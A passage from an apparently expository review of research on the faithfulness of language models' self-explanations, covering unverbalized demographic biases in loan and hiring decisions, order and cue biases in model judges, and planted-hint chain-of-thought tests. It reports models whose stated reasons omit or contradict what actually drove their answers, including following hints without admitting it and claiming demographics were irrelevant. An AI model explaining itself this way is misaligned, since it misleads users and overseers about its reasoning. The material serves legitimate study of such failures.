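The software often tested one concept in several forms, so these counts overstate the number of separate skews. For example, four of Claude's six hiring results concern gender and the other two concern race.

Excluding Grok, all 22 gender effects favoured women, and all 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. These results agree with those of Karvonen and Marks but are not independent of them, because the hiring test used their résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

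The other six effects concerned language. Three models preferred loan applicants who wrote flawless English, and both Gemma models preferred a formal tone. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish. In a smaller follow-up with four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by at most 2.5. This difference suggests that the models responded partly to ethnicity and not only to language skills, but none of the follow-up results remained significant after the full correction.

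Claude Sonnet 4 showed the largest effect on loans, approving applicants described as ethnic minorities 6.0 points more often. It cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, the applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. The model rejected him as a possible fraud risk because of that income when the text described him as Caucasian, but called the same income strong and approved the loan when the text described him as African American.

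Claude was also the only model with a reported religion effect, the 3.7-point preference for minority-religion applicants. The software excluded religion for the other six models because they mentioned it too often.

Such exclusions were very common. On loans, 99 concepts had a significant effect on QwQ-32B's decisions, and the software excluded 96 of them because the model cited them. The excluded effects could be much larger than the reported ones. In hiring, one model accepted local candidates 20 percentage points more often and cited location in every case where it changed the decision. Models therefore mentioned many of the things that influenced them, though an outsider could have guessed many of these too.

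Training a model to reason did not obviously help. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard model, had 104 of its 107 significant effects excluded, almost the same share as QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base. Reasoning models do seem more likely than standard ones to mention that they followed a planted hint in an exam question.

### How to read a low rate of mention

In the invented loan example, the concept may not have caused all 350 flips. The models in this study sampled their answers with some randomness, so a decision could flip even between two identical applications. If the 130 flips against the concept were random, then about 130 of the 220 flips in its favour probably were too, and the concept caused only the other 90. A model that cited the concept in exactly those 90 cases would be perfectly accurate, but its verbalization rate would be 90/350, or 26%, and the search would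 report an unverbalized bias.

The religion result has nearly the same proportions. Its effect size and p-value imply roughly 350 flips, with about 90 more in one direction than in the other. If the other flips were random, a citation rate of 12.4% could mean that Claude cited religion in about half of the cases where it mattered. The evidence on ethnicity is much stronger, because the published figures imply about 150 flips, with about 90 more in one direction, and random flips cannot explain a citation rate as low as 1.7%. They cannot explain the result from Karvonen and Marks either, because none of the 63 flips came with a mention of race or gender.

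The surplus is only a minimum estimate of the effect, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. Running the same application twice would show how many flips are random, but Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one answer per version.

### Small effects, faulty edits and automated graders

Arcuschin and colleagues say their effect sizes should be read as lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline results. This is a good reason to think the search missed some skews, but not that the reported ones are larger than estimated. When only estimates above a high threshold count, those that pass tend to be too large, because chance raised some of them above it. At typical sample sizes, an effect had to be 4 to 5 points to have an 80% chance of detection, and the average reported effect was smaller.

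The results were also only partly repeatable. In five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice. But it never found effects in opposite directions. Even an effect of 3 percentage points would change about 30 decisions per 1,000 applications.

Many edits changed more than the intended concept. The quality check removed 235 of 556 concepts. Résumé length was removed, for example, because the longer résumés also listed more achievements. Some flawed edits remained. In the paper's example of a formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for "a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wants a vacation with his family. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, but the mention of family, rather than the tone, may have been the reason. The edits for gender and race isolate the intended concept better, since most changed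 little more than names and pronouns.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether a response cited a concept. On 100 responses that two of the researchers had also labelled, it agreed with them 84% of the time. When it was wrong, it had usually marked a concept as cited when the researchers had not, which would make the search miss unverbalized biases more often than report false ones.

The definition of a citation also includes statements that a concept was not a factor. Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant because of her religion but writes that religion is irrelevant. This self-report is false, but the search would count religion as verbalized and exclude it. Grok sometimes made such statements in loan decisions, writing for example that an applicant's demographics were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Its short list of unverbalized biases therefore does not show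 that its explanations were accurate, although Arcuschin and colleagues call it the most transparent of the seven models. They also list the exclusion of such statements among their grader's errors, which conflicts with their definition.

To test the whole procedure, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and either hide the preference or state it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and excluded all 40 stated ones. They had told the model always to approve one group and reject the other, so the test gives little evidence of how well the search detects a skew as small as 3 points.

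The choice of 30% as the threshold matters less. Of the 1,185 cases in which the software measured a rate on flipped decisions, only 8% had a rate between 20% and 40%, and more than half were above 50%. The religion result would still have counted as unverbalized with a threshold of 20%.

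## Model judges moved by answer order and claimed popularity

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. The judge either scores a single answer, on a scale such as 1 to 10, or picks the better of two. Developers use the verdicts to rank models and as a reward signal in training, so a skew in the judge can carry over into the models it grades. Many judges also write reasons for their verdicts, and researchers can check these reasons as self-reports.

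An order flip occurs when swapping two answers changes which one the judge prefers. For example, a judge that picks answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first has chosen the first slot both times. The two prompts form a counterfactual pair, like the reordered documents in tests of long prompts.

A single order cannot separate the judge's preference from the effect of position. In the model that Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, propose, θ is the judge's preference for A on a particular item and β is the judge's lean towards the first slot:

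log-odds of A over B when A comes first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds of A over B when A comes second = 2θ − 2β

Testing one order gives only the sum of the judge's preference θ and its lean β. Testing both orders separates them: θ is a quarter of the sum of the two log-odds for A, and β is a quarter of their difference. Suppose β is 0.5. If θ is 1, the log-odds are 3 and 1, so the judge favours A in both orders. If θ is 0.3, they are 1.6 and −0.4, so the chance of A (leaving out ties) falls from 83% to 40% when the order is swapped. A constant lean therefore tends to flip the verdict only on items where the judge's preference is weak.

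### Legal cases with the parties reversed

Real judges are less regular than this model, which gives each of them one fixed lean. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had 20 model configurations decide 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all chosen from cases on which the human judges had disagreed. Other language models wrote the parties' arguments. In one experiment, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the outcome in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

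| Judge | Outcome changed | Party presented first won | Chose the first party in both orders | Chose the second party in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 44% | 3% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 31% | 58% | 23% | 8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 30% | 28% |

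The last two columns follow from the two before them, since a judge that flips has chosen the same slot twice. Mistral's flips nearly all favoured the party presented second, and most of Qwen's favoured the first. GPT-5-nano's flips were almost evenly balanced, so a tester who looked only for an average lean would have found next to nothing in the judge whose outcomes changed most often. According to the published table, seven of the 20 configurations had a significant lean, two towards the first party and five towards the second. (Suttle and Lillis also count a Gemini model in their text, but the table shows no significant lean for it.)

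Some of the changes were probably random. As a control, Suttle and Lillis measured how often each model gave its usual answer to a case when it saw no arguments, and they conclude that reversing the order nearly always had a larger effect than this variation. But their comparison understates how much two runs of the same prompt can differ. Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 15%, of cases, which is more than the 11% that changed after the reversal. The same calculation gives 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below the observed 18%, and 40% for GPT-5-nano, below the observed 58%. Order seems to have affected Claude and GPT-5-nano, but Gemini's changes could all be random.

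### Predicting a flip from one order

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) avoided this problem by having each judge always output its most probable next token. The judges were three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, all small open models. On 100 pairs of answers, rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge.

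Finding flips this way requires judging every pair twice. Shaik and colleagues tested whether activations from the first judgment could predict a flip in the second. The judge wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and then its verdict. They recorded the residual stream just before the verdict and trained a linear probe on it. They used the second judgment, with the answers swapped, only to label each pair as a flip or not. They used 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for testing judges, and never split variants of the same question between the training and test sets.

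They scored the probe by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen flipping pair a higher score than a randomly chosen stable pair. Suppose two flipping pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three stable pairs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The flipping pair scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5. AUC measures only the ranking, so a probe can have a high AUC even if the probabilities it outputs are all too high.

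A probe might succeed by picking up something that is easy to see without it, so the baseline combined the judge's stated confidence, the gap between the two verdicts' logits, the difference in the answers' lengths, and the judge's choice.

| Judge | Pairs that flipped | AUC, combined baseline | AUC, probe | AUC, probe on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
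| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

For the last column, the team trained a probe on JudgeBench and applied it unchanged to 1,802 comparisons from another collection, MT-Bench. If a judge favours the first slot, its verdicts for the first answer are the most likely to flip, so a probe could predict flips just by reading the upcoming verdict from the activation. To check for this, the team compared only pairs with the same choice, and the probe still beat the baseline by 0.11 to 0.13.

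Shaik and colleagues stress that their probe's result is predictive and does not show that the judge uses the information causally. The probe may be detecting that a comparison is close, and close comparisons flip more easily. They accept that their baseline does not cover every measure of difficulty. Still, the activations contained information about the coming flip that the judge's stated confidence and the other features together did not convey. The researchers did not ask the judges for this information, so the experiment does not show whether they could have reported it.

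### Seven cues attached to an answer

Answer order can't affect judges that score a single answer, but other irrelevant features can. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for each of seven kinds of cue. For example, one question asks where a man is if he lies on soft moss and looks up at trees, and every version gives the same answer, a forest. Without the cues, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average score of 5.84 out of 10. The table shows how the cues changed that average.

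| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 96% of reviewers rated it high-quality | −0.46 | 19% did | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | An LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | A known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | An added reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Revision | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | Raw, unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
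| Source | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Tone | Neutral and scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

Claimed popularity lowered the score even when the claim was favourable, though an unfavourable claim lowered it much more. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score from each of the study's seven judges, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). The effects also varied by benchmark. The unfavourable popularity note lowered scores by 2.46 points on a commonsense benchmark but 1.03 on a medical one, and the extremist label had its largest effects on the two benchmarks about social situations.

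Xu and colleagues checked that the cues had not made the answers worse. Graduate students compared the versions for six of the seven cues and rated them as equivalent, within 0.06 of the midpoint on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that the judges overreacted to the notes. But the students saw both versions side by side and could tell that most of the text was identical, while the judge saw only one. Someone who cannot verify an answer may have good reason to give weight to a note that most reviewers disliked it. Because the answers were equally good, the shift can be called a skew in the descriptive sense, but a person in the judge's position might also have been swayed by the note.

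### Estimating and steering a bias direction

The team then looked for these shifts inside three open judges, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B. For each pair they recorded the activation at the last token in every layer and computed

Δh = h(with the cue) − h(without the cue)

The researchers kept only pairs in which the cue moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction. One group of methods summarised the activation differences Δh, for instance by their mean or geometric median, the vector v with the smallest total distance to all the Δh. Another group trained classifiers to separate ordinary activations from strongly displaced ones and took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Within each group, the directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine of at least 0.91. Between the groups, the cosine was 0.55 to 0.65, far above what unrelated directions would give but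 too low for the methods to have found the same direction. The researchers estimate that each cue involves three to five directions in a late layer.

To test whether such a direction v affects scores, they added αv to the judge's activation at one layer. A positive α shifted the scores of ordinary answers as if the cue were present. When an answer did contain the cue, a negative α brought its scores back close to their original level. They tested three unfavourable cues and chose α to move the scores as far as possible while keeping at least 93% of outputs valid and the ranking of answers reasonably intact. Random directions of the same length moved the scores at most a tenth as much.

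Since the team had selected pairs with large score changes, v might just be a direction for low scores. They tested this by steering with the direction for a different cue. That direction moved the scores 2 to 2.5 times less than the matching cue's direction but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. So part of the effect is specific to the cue, and part seems to be common to several cues.

Xu and colleagues describe the direction as sufficient to move the scores and do not claim that the cue normally acts through it. The success of the negative α doesn't show that the cue acts through the direction either, because an upward push can offset a fall in the score whatever caused the fall. A more direct test would keep the cue in the prompt, patch in the component along v from the prompt without the cue, and measure how much of the fall disappears. If most of the fall remained, the cue would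 be acting mainly by another route.

The directions also helped predict whether an unfavourable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. A logistic regression on the activations' components along them had an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used to estimate the directions or train the predictor. A language model that read only the text reached about 0.63. A more flexible predictor did better on familiar benchmarks but transferred less well, with an AUC of 0.75 on the new ones.

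The comparison with text is uneven because the text model had no training on the task, while the regression had learned from many examples of this judge's behaviour. The training and test data also contained the same seven cues, so a predictor that only recognised the popularity note would do better than chance, since that note causes a larger drop in points than an emotional tone does.

### What judges write about their verdicts

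The judges in that experiment normally output only a number, so they gave no reasons to compare with the measured effect. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) did collect reasons. They showed models two proposals for the same machine-learning experiment. One described a published experiment, and the other contained a small edit, typically 2% of the text, that introduced a methodological flaw. They asked the models to choose the sounder proposal, once in each order.

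Counting each order separately, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of items. It flipped, meaning it was right in exactly one order, on 871 of 1,858 items (47%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 258 (14%). These rates are probably higher than on ordinary items, because the researchers had removed items that several models found easy. Some flips may also be random, since each model answered once per order. But when a model was right in only one order, it was often the order with the sound proposal first, and random flips alone would not produce that pattern.

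Ebadian and colleagues checked whether the correct choice in a flip was just luck. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.7, a description of the planted flaw and the reasoning behind each of these choices. In 86% of 8,781 cases, the reasoning had identified the flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. The figure was 92% for Opus 4.6, although its flip rate was among the highest.

These reasons were therefore usually accurate about the proposals but didn't fully explain the verdict, because the model chose the flawed proposal when the order was reversed, even though the flaw was still there. In one example, the flawed proposal left failed runs out of a win rate. The model wrote that this "raises a red flag" when the sound proposal came first, but praised it as a solution to a problem when the sound proposal came second. Suttle and Lillis noticed a cruder mismatch in a few of their legal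 trials, where the model named a winner that contradicted the reasoning it had just given.

The audit graded whether the reasoning identified the flaw, not whether it mentioned the order, so it gives no verbalization rate for order. To measure one, a tester could collect cases where swapping the order flips the verdict, run each order several times to estimate how many flips are random, and count how often the reasoning cites the order as an influence. A judge that sees only one order cannot observe its own flip, but it could write that reading one proposal first affected its view of the other.

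The models' confidence ratings may partly reflect answer order. On items they got right in both orders, several models reported lower confidence and reasoned longer when the sound proposal came second. This was clearest for the Claude Opus models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence every time. Someone reading the longer reasoning might also have concluded that the model was less sure, so the lower ratings are not necessarily evidence of privileged access.

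Scoring each proposal separately removes order effects, but it made every model less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points compared with its per-order accuracy.

### Explanations written after the answer was known

Another way to get a self-report is to tell the model the right answer and ask what led it to its own. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) used this method with three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" from a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was formal and cautious, and the man's was a joke about hockey tickets. Six models had to match the answers to the writers. Random guessing would give an accuracy of one third.

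In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true labels, whether the model had been right or wrong, and asked for an explanation. She counted the explanations that contained a form of the word "stereotype". The accuracy and confidence figures come from sessions where the model saw the texts without any background.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
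|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4, for example, wrote that it had stereotyped enthusiasm for sport as adolescent. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Lee concludes that fluent self-diagnosis does not indicate how well a model judges, and is better understood as plausible text rather than a report of the process behind the answer.

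The first part of that conclusion fits the data, but the second needs other evidence. A model that relies on stereotypes should do badly on texts chosen to contradict them, so DeepSeek's low accuracy is what one would expect if its confessions were true. The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative, because both models attributed the boy's text to the woman in 25 of 42 sessions and to the older man in most of the others, yet DeepSeek mentioned stereotypes 34 times as often. The frequency of such confessions is therefore a poor measure of how much a model stereotypes. It may depend more on how the model usually responds to correction, since DeepSeek also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

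Once models know the right answer, they can describe a plausible cause for a mistake. Their explanations cannot show that they had access to that cause, because an outsider with the texts, the guesses and the true ages could have written the same thing. The word count also does not establish that each mention of stereotypes was a confession. Claude Fable 5, for example, mentioned them in 18 sessions although it was usually right.

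Changes to the prompt are better evidence about what influenced the answers. When Lee added a sentence telling models that writers may adapt their style to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, which suggests that it had been misreading formality. The same sentence had no detectable effect on DeepSeek. Telling models that the texts came from a community-college biology exam lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%. The test used only three texts, so these figures don't measure how often models misjudge writers in general. Researchers could check DeepSeek's confessions directly by rewriting the boy's answer in a casual style, keeping its content, and seeing whether the model then guesses a younger author.

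## Exam questions with a planted hint, and sums explained by the wrong method

DeepSeek V4's reports that stereotypes had influenced its guesses were hard to check because nobody knew for certain what had produced the guesses. A hint test avoids this problem because the researcher plants the influence. The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with a cue that points to one option, usually a wrong one. If the answer changes to that option, the cue presumably caused the change, and the researcher can check the chain of thought for an acknowledgment of this.

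Suppose a tester gives a model 500 questions and picks one wrong option per question as the cue's target. The model already chooses the target on 40 questions without the cue, so the tester discards these. On the other 460, adding the cue moves 150 answers to the target, moves 20 to another option, and leaves 290 unchanged. In 60 of the 150 chains of thought, the model gives the cue as a reason. The admission rate, which is the verbalization rate from the loan and hiring tests applied to a planted cue, is therefore 60/150, or 40%.

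As with the loan decisions, some of the 150 answers might have changed without the cue. To estimate how many, the tester can replace the cue with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If 15 answers then change to the target, the cue caused only about 135 of the changes, and the admission rate is closer to 60/135, or 44%.

The rate also doesn't show how often a model follows the cue. A second model that follows the cue on 20 questions and admits it on 8 has the same rate of 40%, but it follows the cue without admitting it on only 12 questions, compared with 90 for the first model.

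### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin and co-authors ran an early version of this test in 2023 by reordering the options in a prompt so that the right choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. When it led to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

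In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and co-authors tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omission. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

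Standard models seem to mention cues even less often than reasoning models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found a significant difference, even after accounting for false positives. Barez and colleagues give the paper's figures as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a standard model from the same company.

DeepSeek-R1 therefore acknowledged hints at a rate of 39% in one study and 59% in another. The kind of hint can matter even more. In Cornish and Rogers's test on 445 logic puzzles, which Young also summarises, the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

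### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with open weights, ranging from 7 billion parameters to nearly 700 billion for the DeepSeek models. The 498 questions came from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. Each hint was tested in 5,976 runs across the 12 models, and the table shows the results for the five hints that added text. Young used two methods to classify whether a chain of thought acknowledged the hint. One used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, and the other used keyword rules followed by a panel of three models.

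| Hint | Answers moved to the target | Admitted, according to Claude | Admitted, according to rules and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert professor favours the option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
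| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's judgment, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influences overall. They acknowledged the two social-pressure hints least often and the two rule-breaking hints most often. Young had expected them to acknowledge subtle hints least often, but they did not.

The admission rate for the earlier-conversation hint is probably too low, because the study had no control with an irrelevant sentence. The sixth hint only moved the target to the top of the list, and 186 answers switched to it. If a similar number would have switched anyway under the conversation hint, then that hint caused only about 464 of its 650 switches, and the roughly 231 admissions would be about half of those. The correction matters much less for the last two hints, because they changed so many answers.

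The next table shows some of the models. The fourth column is derived from the second and third, and the last comes from a separate analysis that counted keywords in the same runs.

| Model | Answers moved | Admitted, according to Claude | Moved without admission | Keywords in the thinking text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 91 | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 84.9% | 116 | 93.0% |
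| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 301 | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 149 | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 415 | 19.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3% | 429 | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 369 | 32.6% |

Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest admission rate of the 12 models. But Qwen3.5-27B more often followed hints without admitting it, because it followed more than twice as many hints. The fourth column is therefore as relevant as the third to how often a model's reasoning will mislead someone. Size explained little of the variation in admission rates (R² was 0.07). QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which have the same number of parameters, differed by almost 25 percentage points.

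DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate of 74.8% is nearly twice the rate that Chen and co-authors reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the company may have updated the model, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The first reason seems important. His leaked-answer hint included an explicit instruction to use the information, which makes the hint easier to mention as well as harder to ignore.

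The most recent closed model for which these studies report a rate is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026, especially since even two models from the same developer can differ widely.

### Thinking text and final answer

Reasoning models produce a thinking text and then a final answer, and many users read only the answer. Young (2026, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*) searched both texts for keywords such as "professor" or "unauthorized" in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint.

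| | Keyword in the answer | No keyword in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword in the thinking text | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| No keyword in the thinking text | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, only the thinking text contained a sign of the hint. GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme example, with keywords in 93% of its thinking texts and none of its 819 answers. The professor's opinion appeared in both the thinking text and the answer 58.8% of the time, but keywords appeared only in the thinking text in 72.2% of cases with the earlier conversation and 62.7% of cases with the leaked answer.

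In *Lie to Me*, Young concludes from the gap that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a keyword count, because a thinking text may run to thousands of words and so has far more chances than the answer to contain a word like "source" or "consistent" by accident. The prompt also asked the model to select exactly one option, not to list its influences, and a brief answer will leave out most of what came before it. Young's later paper proposes instead that the gap is a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer, but it doesn't test this.

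Whatever the explanation, a person who checks only the final answers of these models will miss most of the hints that affected them. Reading the thinking text as well will reveal more of those hints, but a keyword there does not prove that the model gave the hint as its reason.

### What counts as admitting a hint

The two judging methods disagree by almost 13 percentage points overall, although they graded the same 10,276 chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examines this disagreement and adds a third method, the keyword rules alone. The rules gave an overall admission rate of 74.4%, the rules and panel together gave 82.6%, and Claude gave 69.7%. (The published rates by hint type imply about 82% for the rules alone, so one set of those figures must be wrong.)

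The largest gap concerns the professor's opinion. Both methods found an admission in 1,095 cases and neither did in 54. In 883 cases only the rules and panel found one, and in 2 cases only Claude did. The raw agreement is 56.5%, which sounds better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them answers yes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

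The rules and panel answered yes 97.3% of the time and Claude 53.9% of the time. By chance, both would answer yes in 52.4% of cases and no in 1.2%, a total of 53.7% after rounding. They actually agreed in 56.5% of cases, so κ is (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537), or 0.06, barely better than chance. κ was 0.42 for the hint about the grader.

The gap arises mainly because the keyword rules accept any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. For example, a chain of thought might note the professor's preference for B, work through the chemistry and conclude that B is right. The rules count this as an admission, but a strict judge may not, because the chemistry is presented as the reason for the answer. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is first of the 12 by the rules and panel but seventh by Claude's judgment, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think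 rises from ninth to third.

Young concludes that rates from studies with different classifiers aren't meaningfully comparable, and recommends reporting a range. He doesn't say which classifier is right, and he had no human labels to check them against. The panel also read only the first 4,000 characters of each thinking text, or roughly 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3-7B-Think typically wrote more than 3,800 tokens, so the panel could miss an admission near the end.

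His conclusion about comparisons seems right, and it applies to the 25% and 39% from 2025 too. The hint test still has some use, because even the most generous method found no admission in 1,791 cases, and chance moves are unlikely to account for all of them. One reason to prefer the stricter standard here is that a self-report should identify what drove the answer, and an explanation that mentions the professor but credits the chemistry does not. A mention is enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present.

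### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a different objection. They argue that a transformer's computation is spread over many components at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. On their view, a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete but still faithful to how the model reached its answer.

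They support this with three experiments, mainly on small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The usual hint test classed at least 80% of these models' chains of thought as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava first applied other tests to the same chains. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the model had been using the text. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains, and in one setting for 60%. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

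The second experiment asks whether the model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. Suppose that n of a model's sampled responses to a question follow the hint and c of those mention it. The chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 responses of which 2 mention the hint, the value is 20% for k = 1 and 67% for k = 4. For a hint from a professor, the model gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. For hints in tags or in visual markers, extra attempts made almost no difference.

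Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign of incompleteness. However, this measure cannot fall as k grows, and it rises whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't. If every response had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would be enough to reach 90%. They reply that lucky mentions should produce similar curves for all hints, but a hint that the model almost never mentions would give a flat curve anyway. Also, a user normally gets one response, and the hint test measures what that response contains.

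The third experiment is the most informative. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the chain of thought. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question x and chain of thought c. Let x′ be the question with the hint, and c′ the chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint. Then

direct effect = average of [ p(x′, c) − p(x, c) ]

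indirect effect = average of [ p(x, c′) − p(x, c) ]

If the probability is 0.10 with the plain question and plain chain, 0.40 after adding the hint to the question, and 0.45 after substituting only the chain, the direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.35. In the experiment, all the small models showed a clear indirect effect for the professor's hint, even though the chains did not mention it. So these chains influenced the answer rather than just being added after the model had settled on it. When the hint was in tags, the direct effect usually exceeded the indirect effect, which was negative for one larger reasoning model.

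Barez and colleagues reply that a faithful explanation has to identify all the causally important factors. That would include a hint that changes the answer, though they don't require a chain of thought to describe every internal operation. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount is still dangerous. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers, and 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain of thought reflects the model's computation.

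This dispute is partly about what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava show that the written steps can affect the answer, and they explicitly don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. But when a hint affects the answer through those steps, the explanation can still be very misleading. For example, a professor's opinion may lead a model to write a one-sided argument, which then produces the answer, without the reader learning why the argument was one-sided. Because of that omission, the model's account doesn't match the measured influence, whether or not the steps are called faithful.

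Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. Its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, so most of its detections were wrong and it missed most of the real mentions. They got the same findings when they repeated the first experiment using only chains that contained none of the hint's words. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) avoids planted hints. It measures how much each step depends on earlier text and compares the result with the earlier steps that logically support it.

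### Attribution graphs

All these tests examine the model from outside. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happens between the prompt and the answer in individual responses of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

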